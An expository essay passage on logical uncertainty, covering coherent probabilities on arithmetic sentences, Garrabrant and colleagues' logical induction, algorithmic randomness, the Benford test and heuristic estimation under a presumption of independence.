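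Epstein also sees a conflict between the postulate and constructor theory, an approach to physics proposed by David Deutsch that classifies tasks as possible or impossible. If it is possible to find a long prefix of Ω, that counts against the postulate. If it is impossible, constructor theory needs an explanation, since a machine with those digits built in would be no harder to make than one with any other string of the same length.

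Someone who shares Gödel's hope can reply more directly that Levin's argument assumes what it needs to prove, namely that deterministic and random models can explain mathematical insight. Gödel denied that a machine could imitate this insight. Levin concedes that nothing rules out an elementary source of information with no further explanation, and compares the postulate to the principle that no engine can generate power from uniform heat. Neither is provable, but proven results support both. The comparison is fair to the logic of the argument, although the heat principle also has a long record of experimental tests. It is hard to see how anyone could test the postulate this way, because recognising a large amount of information about Ω would require already knowing many of its digits.

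## Giving probabilities to statements that are already true or false

Coin flips cannot complete arithmetic, but a reasoner who cannot settle a statement can still consider it more or less likely. Suppose someone gives probability 0.1 to the claim that digit 10^100 of π is a 7. In betting terms, this means they consider 10 cents a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise, so they would gladly buy it for less or sell it for more. In terms of frequencies, if they give probability 0.1 to many such claims, about a tenth of them should be true. The bet on digit 10^100 may never be settled, but the same person also has prices for digits that somebody will calculate, and those prices can be judged against the results.

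### The demand to know every theorem

The laws of probability do not allow a probability of 0.1 for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Under these laws, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the digit. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2 and give it probability 1. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so the claim must have probability 0.

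The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, before Savage and Hacking took it up. Good and Hacking both proposed weaker laws for limited reasoners. One such proposal applies the law about A and B only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, this leaves open what the probabilities should be before anyone has found the proof.

The standard argument for the laws of probability makes the difficulty worse. The argument is that people who violate the laws are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which they lose money however things turn out. But suppose someone sells for 50 cents a contract that pays $1 if a certain sentence is true. If the sentence is a theorem, they are sure to lose 50 cents. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't. A person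 would therefore have to know every theorem to be safe from every Dutch book.

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what probabilities such an ideal reasoner would assign. Probabilities are coherent if every theorem of PA has probability 1 and if, whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Coherent probabilities are equivalent to a distribution over the completions of PA, in which the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the completions that contain it. For example, if a reasoner gives probability 0.7 to one completion and 0.3 to another, every sentence has probability 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1.

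Gaifman also considered the natural-seeming condition that the probability that every number has some property should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. In arithmetic this condition removes all uncertainty. If a program never halts, PA proves for each t that it is still running after t steps. Each of these statements therefore has probability 1, and by the condition so does the claim that the program never halts. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, extend this argument to more complicated sentences and show that every true arithmetical sentence must have probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, so no program could produce these probabilities, or even a series of guesses that converges to them.

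*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and co-authors, lists desirable properties for probabilities on sentences, including that examples can confirm a universal statement, and proves that probabilities with all of these properties exist. But according to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process approximates such probabilities.

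### Why no program can calculate coherent probabilities

Without Gaifman's further condition, sentences that PA leaves open can have probabilities between 0 and 1. The probabilities are still uncomputable. If a program could calculate the coherent probability of any sentence as accurately as we liked, we could use it to build a completion of PA.

We go through all sentences in order, each time keeping either the sentence or its negation. Suppose the sentences kept so far have a joint probability of 0.3. The next sentence, S, divides this into the probability that S is also true and the probability that its negation is. We keep a side that has at least a third of the 0.3, which is 0.1. To find one, the program calculates both sides to within 0.025 and picks a side whose calculated value is at least 0.125, since its true probability must then be at least 0.1. There is always such a side, because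 the larger one has a probability of at least 0.15. We don't require the more probable side because the two might be exactly equal, and then no number of calculated digits would show which to keep.

After n sentences, the ones we have kept have a joint probability of at least 3^(−n). This is small but above zero, so PA cannot refute them, because anything PA refutes has probability 0. The program would therefore list a completion of PA, which no program can do. (Mercier and colleagues use a looser rule, which keeps any side whose probability is above zero.)

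Another proof uses coin flips. If a program could calculate a coherent distribution, a machine that flips coins could use it to pick a completion of PA at random. But any such machine has probability zero of producing a completion, so no program can calculate a coherent distribution.

Some coherent probabilities are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can output a series of estimates that converges to each of them. Mercier and colleagues construct examples by mixing several completions that are also computable in the limit. They consider such probabilities useless in practice, because no one ever knows how far the current estimate is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low.

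### Theories built from random sentences

A mixture of a few completions is rather arbitrary. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) describes a more principled distribution. A process that never stops draws sentences at random from a simple grammar, in which longer sentences are less likely. It adds each sentence to a list unless the sentence contradicts those already there. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually appears on the list. To apply this to arithmetic, we can start the list with the axioms of PA.

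These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts the list, so with probability 1 someone who keeps drawing will eventually add it. For any other sentence F, exactly one of F and its negation eventually appears. Suppose each draw gives F with probability 0.0002 and its negation with probability 0.0001. If no other sentences on the list decided between them, F would appear first with probability 2/3. In practice other sentences often do, because adding any sentence that implies F rules out the negation.

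By the argument above, no program can calculate these probabilities. A program can't always tell which sentences to discard, because a search for a contradiction may go on forever. Demski's approximation builds one list after another. While building list number t, it spends time t looking for a contradiction after each new sentence, and removes the sentence if it finds one. It stops when it draws F or the negation of F, records which it was, and starts the next list. As t grows, undetected contradictions become rarer, and the proportion of lists that end with F approaches the right probability. The random draws are convenient but unnecessary, because an ordinary program could calculate the chance of each result by going through the possible draws.

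*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later version, by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a co-author, which draws whole programs that list sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version does not predict observations as well as Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives shorter ones more weight. The proof sketch for this claim has an acknowledged gap.

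Convergence to coherent probabilities is also a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program running on the input 7. Until the program finishes, a reasoner might give probability 1 both to the claim that it will output 0 and to the claim that it will output 1. The reasoner could still be coherent in the limit, since it eventually corrects each mistake. But a sensible person would notice much earlier that the two claims cannot both be true.

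### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted the probabilities assigned to mathematical statements to become sensible before those statements are proved. Their approach keeps the idea of a Dutch book but limits what the bookmaker can do.

On each day n, a program publishes a finite list of theorems, such as all those with a proof in PA of at most n characters. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for shares in every sentence, and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

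The bookmakers are programs called traders. Each day a trader buys or sells shares in sentences, based on all the prices so far, including that day's. Its running time on day n must be at most some fixed power of n. A small change in prices must change its trades only slightly.

Most sentences are not yet settled on any given day, so we need a way to value a trader's shares. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "plausible world", an assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are bounded across all days and plausible worlds, but its possible gains are not.

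For example, suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, that one trader buys a share every day, and that the theorem appears on day 20. On day 19 the trader has spent $9.50 and would lose it all if the sentence were false. From day 20 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is 50 cents ahead on each share it has bought. It never risked more than $9.50, and its profit grows without limit.

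A trader can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. Suppose that PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the theorem "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The trader needs no opinion about which sentence is true. *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology*, an online discussion, compares this freedom to that of scientific laws, which also leave many questions open. The conservation of energy, for instance, does not determine the half-life of tritium.

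A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This is a much weaker requirement than safety from every Dutch book. A trader that bets on a theorem early may make some money, but no efficient trader can keep making money forever at limited risk.

### How the prices are found

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces the prices. The algorithm first lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every allowed time limit and treating a program that exceeds its limit as making no trade.

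Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget. For every trader k and every whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars in a plausible world, by scaling down any order that might exceed the budget. Profits add to what a copy can spend, so copies that trade well can keep placing large orders, while those that trade badly run out of money.

All the copies then pool their orders in a single firm, where the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can lose is the sum of all the budgets multiplied by their weights. The weights for k add up to 1, and

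1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2,

so the firm can never lose more than $2. But if any one trader exploits the prices, so does the firm. Suppose that trader 3 can do it with a budget of $4. Its weight is 2^(−7), or 1/128, so when it has made $1,280 the firm has made $10 from it. The other copies have lost at most $2 of that.

The algorithm must now choose prices from which the firm cannot profit. Suppose the firm trades in only one sentence and buys 6 − 10p shares at a price of p dollars. It buys three shares at 30 cents and sells three at 90 cents. At 60 cents it does not trade, so the algorithm chooses that price. If the firm wanted to buy at every price, the algorithm would set the price at $1, the most a share can be worth, so the firm still could not profit.

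With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist, because the orders change continuously with the prices. A trader that bought at any price below 60 cents and sold at any price from 60 cents upwards would spoil this, since there would be no price at which it stopped. (The same continuity lets logical inductors give reasonable prices to sentences about their own prices.)

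The algorithm cannot always find such prices exactly. Instead it tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices from which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Over all days the firm then gains less than

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

The firm therefore does not exploit the prices, and so neither does any efficient trader.

The algorithm is deterministic and uses no coin flips. It lists programs, adds up their orders and searches for prices, so two runs with the same theorems give exactly the same probabilities, such as a price of 10 cents for a digit of π.

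### What the prices converge to

Many properties of logical inductors follow from imagining a trader that would profit if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If some price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it when it was high. The trader would make at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk. (An actual trader has to phase its orders in gradually, to satisfy the rule about continuity.)

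The final prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 10 cents a day by buying shares. If PA proved that A and B are not both true, but the final price of "A or B" differed from the sum of the final prices of A and B, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one. So a logical inductor's prices are computable on every day, but they converge to a coherent distribution that no program can calculate.

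The price of a sentence that PA leaves open never converges to 0 or 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, spending no more than $1 in total. The sentence stays true in some plausible world, and in that world the value of the shares grows without limit. The statement that PA is consistent is one of these sentences, so its price never converges to 1. Logical inductors therefore do not satisfy Gaifman's further condition, although for each particular length, the price of the statement that no proof of that length contains a contradiction does converge to 1.

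Prices can also become accurate long before the proofs appear. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. PA cannot prove that the output is always 0, 1 or 2, but it can prove each case by tracing the run. The nth case is quick to write down, even if tracing the run would take until long after day n. If the price of the nth case on day n were below 99 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect $1. That price must therefore approach $1 as n grows.

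In the same way, if an efficient method generates programs that all halt, a logical inductor learns to give high prices to the claims that they halt. This does not solve the halting problem, because the price on any day is not a definite answer. The claim that a program halts may have a low price until it halts. And if a program runs forever but PA cannot prove this, the price of the claim that it halts does not converge to zero. Where no efficient trader can find a pattern, as seems likely for distant digits of π, the prices approach the overall frequency, which is about 10% for the digit 7.

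### Guarantees without deadlines

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Its prices for the first million days could be replaced with nonsense, and it would still meet the criterion. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee anything about how good today's price for Goldbach's conjecture is.

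No program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. If one could, we could find out whether PA proves a given sentence by running two searches side by side. The first would be for a proof. The second would be for a day, later than the calculated one, on which the price was still too low, using smaller and smaller margins. If PA does not prove the sentence, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always end, and we could decide which sentences are theorems. That would let us solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

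The algorithm is also extremely slow. To check a single list of prices, it considers every way of making the traded sentences true or false, and 100 sentences can give up to 2^100 combinations. It may have to check a huge number of lists before finding a suitable one, and it repeats the search every day. Limiting the traders to shorter running times would make it faster, but the prices would then reflect fewer patterns. There is also no obvious way to focus the algorithm on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and the facts relevant to it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. They hope it will lead to usable methods, and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors.

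Mercier and colleagues' complaint about probabilities computable in the limit applies to a logical inductor's final prices, because nobody can tell how close today's prices are to them. A defender can fairly reply that the limit isn't all that matters, because the reasoner's beliefs are the daily prices, which have merits of their own before they converge. However, there is also no guarantee of when those merits will appear. Mercier and colleagues would like a computable probability that respects some logic without requiring knowledge of every theorem. For example, a reasoner might have to accept B only after learning both A and that A implies B. The paper leaves constructing such a probability to future work.

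Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, one of them can search for a proof in PA that the other will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one. Such a program cannot express partial confidence. Levine points out that a logical inductor could assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they would not protect a player who meets an unfamiliar opponent once.

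### Learning arithmetic from examples

A logical inductor learns only from theorems, which a program can list. *Probably Algorithmically True* (2003), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, sets out an argument that ordinary statistical learning could do more, and find something close to a procedure for deciding which sentences are theorems. Shalizi presented the argument as an amusement that contained at least one fatal error. An accompanying post, *Learning Your Way Around Gödel's Theorem* (2003), offered a prize to the first reader who found the mistakes.

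Let D be the function that gives 1 for every theorem and 0 for every other sentence. D exists, although no program computes it. We draw a large random sample of sentences and look for the neural network of a given size that misclassifies the fewest. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, if the sample is large enough, this network will very probably do almost as well on new sentences as the best network of that size. Larger networks can approximate D more closely, so the error rate should fall towards zero as we increase the sample and the network size together. The networks seem to converge to D, although each one is a computable function.

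The argument breaks down because counting a network's mistakes requires knowing which sentences in the sample are theorems. A search for proofs eventually confirms every theorem, but it never confirms that a sentence is not one. If we gave up after a million steps and labelled the remaining sentences as non-theorems, the network would learn to recognise sentences with short proofs, which a program can do anyway. Labelling samples of every size correctly would require D itself. Shalizi did not name the fatal error, but wrote that nobody could repair it without circularity, which fits this one. A halting oracle could supply the labels, but then the information would come from the oracle rather than from the learning, just as it came from the bias of the specially chosen coin.

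Even with correct labels, a low error rate would not be very impressive, because a lookup table can achieve one. Suppose that 99% of the sentences we draw have at most 1,000 symbols. There are finitely many such sentences, so a table can hold the right answer for each of them, and a program that uses the table is wrong at most 1% of the time. Longer tables give even lower error rates. Each of these programs exists, but D is still uncomputable because no program can produce the whole sequence of tables.

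## Treating a deterministic sequence as random

A logical inductor eventually prices the far digits of π like rolls of a ten-sided die, although π is far from algorithmically random. Its first trillion digits have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 40 bits plus the length of a short program, while a trillion rolls of the die would almost certainly need about 3.3 trillion bits. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which matters to a reasoner who has to bet before finishing the calculation.

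### Complexity under a time limit

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Raising t never increases it, and once t is large enough it equals K(x). Unlike K(x), it is computable, because a program can run every candidate for t steps and check which ones have printed x.

The million digits of π that start at place 10^100 have a complexity of perhaps a few thousand bits if there is no time limit. With a limit of 10^20 steps, no known program could calculate these digits in time. Known methods take at least roughly N steps to find digit N, even the formula that Simon Plouffe found in 1995, which gives a binary digit without the ones before it. If no much faster method exists, the best anyone could do is quote the digits in full, which takes about 3.3 million bits, the same as for a million rolls of the die.

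A digit of π can be treated as random only if the time limit is small compared with the digit's position. A laptop prints the first million digits in about a second, so those digits are simple even under a modest limit. The limit matters in the same way in logical induction, where a trader's time on day n is at most a fixed power of n. That is enough time to calculate the nth digit of π but not, as far as anyone knows, the digit at position 2^n.

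### Sequences that no bettor can beat

Betting gives another way to define randomness. A bettor starts with $1 and sees the digits of a binary sequence one at a time. Before each digit, the bettor stakes some of the money on 0 or 1 at even odds. A martingale is a function d that gives the bettor's capital after each possible string of digits. Because the odds are fair, it satisfies

d(σ) = (d(σ0) + d(σ1)) / 2,

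where σ0 and σ1 are the string σ followed by a 0 or a 1. The bettor beats a sequence if the capital grows beyond every limit.

A bettor who starts with $1, calculates the binary digits of π and stakes everything on each one has 2^n dollars after n digits. Against a fair coin, any strategy has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000, so the chance of winning without limit is zero. But for every sequence, some bettor wins without limit by happening to stake everything on the right digit each time, so a definition of randomness has to restrict which bettors are allowed.

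Richard von Mises proposed a restriction of this kind in 1919, using frequencies instead of money. A rule decides whether to select each digit by looking only at the earlier ones, and in a random sequence half of the selected digits must still be 1s in the long run. In 1940 Alonzo Church made this definition precise by allowing only computable rules.

Jean Ville had already found a weakness in 1939. For any list of selection rules, he constructed a sequence that passes them all although its 1s never fall behind its 0s. A bettor who starts with $1 and stakes $1 on 1 every time never runs out of money on such a sequence, because the bettor's capital is always $1 plus the lead of the 1s over the 0s. The capital also grows without limit, because the lead does. If the lead did not grow without limit, some lead, say 5, would come up again and again while smaller leads eventually stopped. From then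 on, every digit after a lead of 5 would have to be a 1, and the sequence would fail a rule that selected those digits.

Martingales avoid this weakness, and the kind of randomness depends on which martingales are allowed. A sequence is computably random if no computable martingale beats it. It is partial computably random if it also defeats martingales whose programs may run forever on some histories. It is Martin-Löf random if it also defeats martingales whose values a program can only approximate from below. Each wider class of martingales beats some sequences that the narrower one cannot.

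The widest class of bettors matches Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a bettor sets aside 2^(−m) dollars for each m-bit program and stakes that money on whatever the program prints. (If no valid program is the beginning of another, these amounts add up to at most $1.) If a 900-bit program prints the first 1,000 digits of the sequence, the money set aside for it starts at 2^(−900) dollars and doubles 1,000 times, ending at 2^100 dollars. So this bettor beats any sequence whose beginnings can be compressed by more and more bits. Nobody can calculate the bettor's exact capital, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print something later.

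### Bettors who toss coins

*Algorithmic Randomness with Probabilistic Strategies and Intermediate Success* (Buss and Minnes, 2013) studies computable bettors who decide at random whether to bet on the next digit or wait. Whether tossing coins helps a bettor depends on what counts as success.

Coin flips don't help a bettor whose capital must grow without limit with probability 1. The sequences on which no such bettor can succeed are exactly the partial computably random ones. If bettors must also keep betting forever with probability 1 on every sequence, the sequences on which none can succeed are the computably random ones.

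If only the bettor's average capital has to grow without limit, coins help a great deal, and the undefeated sequences are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Instead of giving every program a share of the dollar, as the earlier bettor did, a bettor with coins can flip them to pick a single program, choosing each m-bit program with probability 2^(−m). The bettor then waits for that program's output and stakes everything on it. In the example above, the average capital after 1,000 digits is at least 2^(−900) × 2^1000 = 2^100 dollars, even though almost every individual run loses its dollar or waits forever.

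Buss and Minnes also studied bettors who succeed with some probability between 0 and 1. If one bettor can beat a sequence with probability 1%, another can beat it with probability 99%. No such bettor can beat a Martin-Löf random sequence, but Buss and Minnes left open whether there are other sequences that none of these bettors can beat.

### The Benford test

A reasoner with limited time needs a version of these ideas for lists of mathematical statements. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) begins with a sequence of numbers that quickly become enormous. The first is 3^3 = 27 and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it, and the later ones are larger still. Probably no one will ever know the first digit of the third number. What probability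 should a reasoner give to that digit being a 1?

All of these numbers are powers of 3. Among the first twenty powers of 3, six begin with a 1, the first two being 19,683 and 177,147. In the long run the proportion is log10(2), or about 0.30103, an instance of Benford's law. A power 3^k begins with a 1 when the fractional part of k × log10(3) is below log10(2), and these fractional parts are evenly spread between 0 and 1. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the nth number beginning with a 1 converges to log10(2).

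A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the program, so there is a general version that covers every "irreducible pattern". This is a series of provable or refutable sentences in which no quick selection rule finds a part with an unusual share of theorems. Precisely, there must be a probability p and a constant c such that, for every selection rule that is k bits long and every m from 3 upwards, the share of theorems among the first m sentences it selects differs from p by less than

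c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

These are the selection rules of von Mises and Church with a time limit. Longer rules are allowed larger deviations from p because there are more of them, so some will select an unusual-looking part by chance. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the share found by a 20-bit rule may differ from p by up to 3.2 percentage points among a million sentences, but only by about 0.004 points among a trillion. If independent tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were theorems, the result would, with probability 1, be an irreducible pattern. The first digits of the giant numbers are only conjectured to form one.

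The algorithm that passes the general test has to find the right class of sentences to compare a new one with. It tries many candidate probabilities P. For each one, a short program X picks out a class that contains the new sentence, such as all the sentences about giant numbers, and a short program Y picks out another, such as the sentences with an even n. The algorithm penalizes P if the share of theorems among the settled sentences in both classes is far from P, and also if X is long. For each Y, it takes the X with the lowest penalty. It then scores P by the highest of these penalties across all Y and outputs the P with the lowest score.

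If P is the right value, choosing the pattern as X keeps the penalty low for every Y, because no Y picks out an unusual part of it. If P is wrong, choosing the pattern as Y makes the penalty grow as more sentences are settled, because the share of theorems is close to the right value and away from P, whatever short X is paired with it.

It was not clear whether this algorithm's probabilities converge for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether one program could pass the general test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Logical inductors, which came a year later, converge to coherent probabilities. They also learn frequencies, under a slightly different definition of a patternless series.

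### Betting on the digits of π

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list, each of which the axioms prove or refute. Suppose the share of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient method can select using the prices so far. (The definition also allows the method to give sentences partial weights.) Then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p.

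For example, let the nth sentence be "the digit of π in place 2^n is a 7", and suppose the price is always 15 cents although one in ten of these digits is a 7. A trader sells a share and waits for a proof to settle it before selling another. After 1,000 sales, the trader has received $150 and paid out about $100. The trader has to wait because each open sale could lose another 85 cents, so selling every day would put no limit on possible losses. The days of the sales depend on when proofs appear, so the frequency must hold for selections from the series as well as for the whole series.

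Waiting makes this correction extremely slow. If the digit in place 2^n is settled on day 2^n, a trader who starts on day 1 can sell again on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not until day 2^65,536. The theorem is still true, because it puts no limit on how long the correction can take.

A short run of digits can also look exploitable when it isn't. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) describes how William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published π to 607 places in 1853. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that only 44 of these digits were 7s. Someone who had charged 10 cents per digit for a contract that paid $1 if the digit was a 7 would have received $60.70 and paid out $44, a profit of $16.70. With random digits, the profit would typically fluctuate by about $7.40.

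A random sequence of the same length would have so few 7s only about once in 80 tries, but De Morgan could have noticed a shortage of any digit, and the chance that at least one of the ten digits would be that scarce is about 1 in 9. Shanks's digits were also wrong after place 527, as D. F. Ferguson found in the 1940s. The correct first 1,000 digits of pi contain 95 sevens, so the same bets would have earned $5.

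### Whether π is normal

A number is normal in base 10 if every block of k digits appears with long-run frequency 10^(−k). Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, because the digits computed so far fit the pattern and a number picked at random is normal with probability 1. But *Can π generate itself?* (2026) noted in August that no proof was known, and news coverage up to early December reported none. Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* points out that nobody has even proved that the digit 5 keeps appearing forever.

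Results for other familiar numbers are weak too. For example, Bailey (2024) notes that the first n binary digits of √2 must include at least √n ones. In binary, the number of 1s in a product is at most the number in one factor times the number in the other. If √2 is cut off after n digits and then squared, the result is just below 2, so it begins with a long row of 1s. For the first million digits, this guarantees 1,000 ones, but if √2 is normal, there should be about 500,000.

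Normality would not justify the bets on places 2^n, because these places are so rare that every one of them could hold a 7 without affecting the overall frequencies. A normal number can also be completely predictable. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) mention Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, which is normal but lists the whole numbers in order, so anyone who spots the rule can win every bet on its digits.

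### Complexity in logical induction

Logical inductors learn frequencies without ever calculating a Kolmogorov complexity, but complexity appears in two theorems about their final prices. For a sentence F, let K(F) be its complexity, again in a language where no valid program is the beginning of another. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a single constant C above zero such that every sentence F that PA does not refute has a final price of at least

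C × 2^(−K(F)).

Likewise, the final price of a sentence that PA does not prove is at least this far below $1.

To see why, suppose that no such C existed. Then for every k, some sentence F that PA does not refute would have a final price below 2^(−K(F)−2k). A trader could find it by running programs that print sentences and watching the prices, then buy 2^k shares for less than 2^(−K(F)−k) dollars. The values of 2^(−K(F)) for all sentences add up to at most 1, so all the purchases for a given k cost at most 2^(−k) dollars. The total cost for all k from 1 up is therefore at most $1. But F stays true in some plausible world, where the shares are worth 2^k dollars. Since k can be as large as we like, the trader's possible gains have no limit.

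This sets a minimum price but does not rank sentences by length, so a long sentence can have a price near $1. The minimum is tiny for most sentences of interest. If the shortest program for F has 1,000 bits, the minimum is C × 2^(−1000). The final price of a sentence that PA leaves open is already never $0 or $1, and the theorem adds a guaranteed minimum distance from both, which is larger for simpler sentences.

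The other theorem compares logical inductors with the universal semimeasure, the basis of Solomonoff induction. For a string σ, M(σ) is the probability that a universal machine reading coin flips prints output beginning with σ. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on to the language of arithmetic, without any axioms about them. The final price of "b1 and not b2 and b3" then serves as the probability that an unknown sequence begins with 101. They prove that, for some constant C above zero, the final price for every string σ is at least C × M(σ).

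This limits how much worse the final prices can be than M at predicting a sequence. Suppose a forecaster gets a penalty of log2(1/q) bits for giving probability q to what happened. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. If C is 1/1,024, the total penalty for the final prices is at most 10 bits more than the penalty for M, however long the sequence is.

The reverse does not hold, because for some strings the final price exceeds M(σ) by an arbitrarily large factor. The table of program outputs, which coin flips have probability zero of filling in correctly, provides an example. A logical inductor's final prices give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. One such theory adds the axiom bi to PA whenever the ith computation outputs 1, and "not bi" whenever it outputs 0. The final prices therefore give correct tables some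 fixed positive probability, however many entries we consider, while the probability under M falls to zero. Only the final prices have this advantage, and no program can calculate them.

### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often estimate how common something is without first collecting examples. Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are primes that differ by 2. About 1/ln n of the numbers near n are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 1/(ln n)² of the time. Adding this up over all n below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

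But the two events are not independent. n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is 1/2 instead of 1/4, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3 instead of 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood made this calculation in 1923.

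| | Pairs below 1 million | Pairs below 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | about 6,250 | about 333,500 |
| Corrected for every prime | 8,248 | 440,368 |
| Actual number | 8,169 | 440,312 |

The corrected estimate implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, but nobody had announced a proof of this by early December 2026. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that this tempted them to become more confident that there are infinitely many twin primes, but that they had no way to say by how much. Others soon reduced Zhang's bound to 246, where it stayed until August 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lowered it to 186, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼*, 2026).

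In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a theory. They start from the rule that, without information about how X and Y are related, one should estimate the average of X × Y as the average of X times the average of Y. A "heuristic estimator" would estimate a mathematical quantity from a list of arguments about it, and revise the estimate as new arguments came in. They list properties a sensible estimator should have and report that no known candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones.

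One difficulty is that someone could move an estimate a long way by choosing which correct arguments to present. For twin primes below a million, the argument about 2 raises the estimate from about 6,250 pairs to 12,500, which is further from the truth. The argument about 3 then lowers it to about 9,370.

An estimator of this kind would also treat examples differently than a logical inductor would. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, describes a function of n-bit inputs for which an initial argument gives an estimated average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It should estimate the average as 100/2^n, because it has no argument that connects those inputs with the rest. A logical inductor that had seen a long enough run of 1s would expect more of them.

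### Where independence fails

The presumption of independence fails badly when events have a hidden common cause. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an event that needs three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the event has a probability of 10^(−18). If they are really the same condition written in three ways, the probability is 10^(−6), a trillion times higher. Milder errors occur in circuits that use an input twice. If one part of a circuit outputs 1 when bits A and B are both 1, and another does so when A and C are both 1, each part outputs 1 for a quarter of all inputs. Assuming independence gives 1/16 as the fraction of inputs for which both parts output 1, but the correct fraction is 1/8.

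Algebra can also create connections that are hard to see. Suppose we look for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³. There are about N² pairs a and b of size around N, and about 1 in 3N² numbers the size of N³ is a cube. If we treat a³ + b³ as a random number of that size, we expect about the same number of solutions each time N doubles, which suggests infinitely many in total. Leonhard Euler proved in the 18th century that there are none. Solutions to equations of this type can be combined to make new ones, so they don't occur independently of one another.

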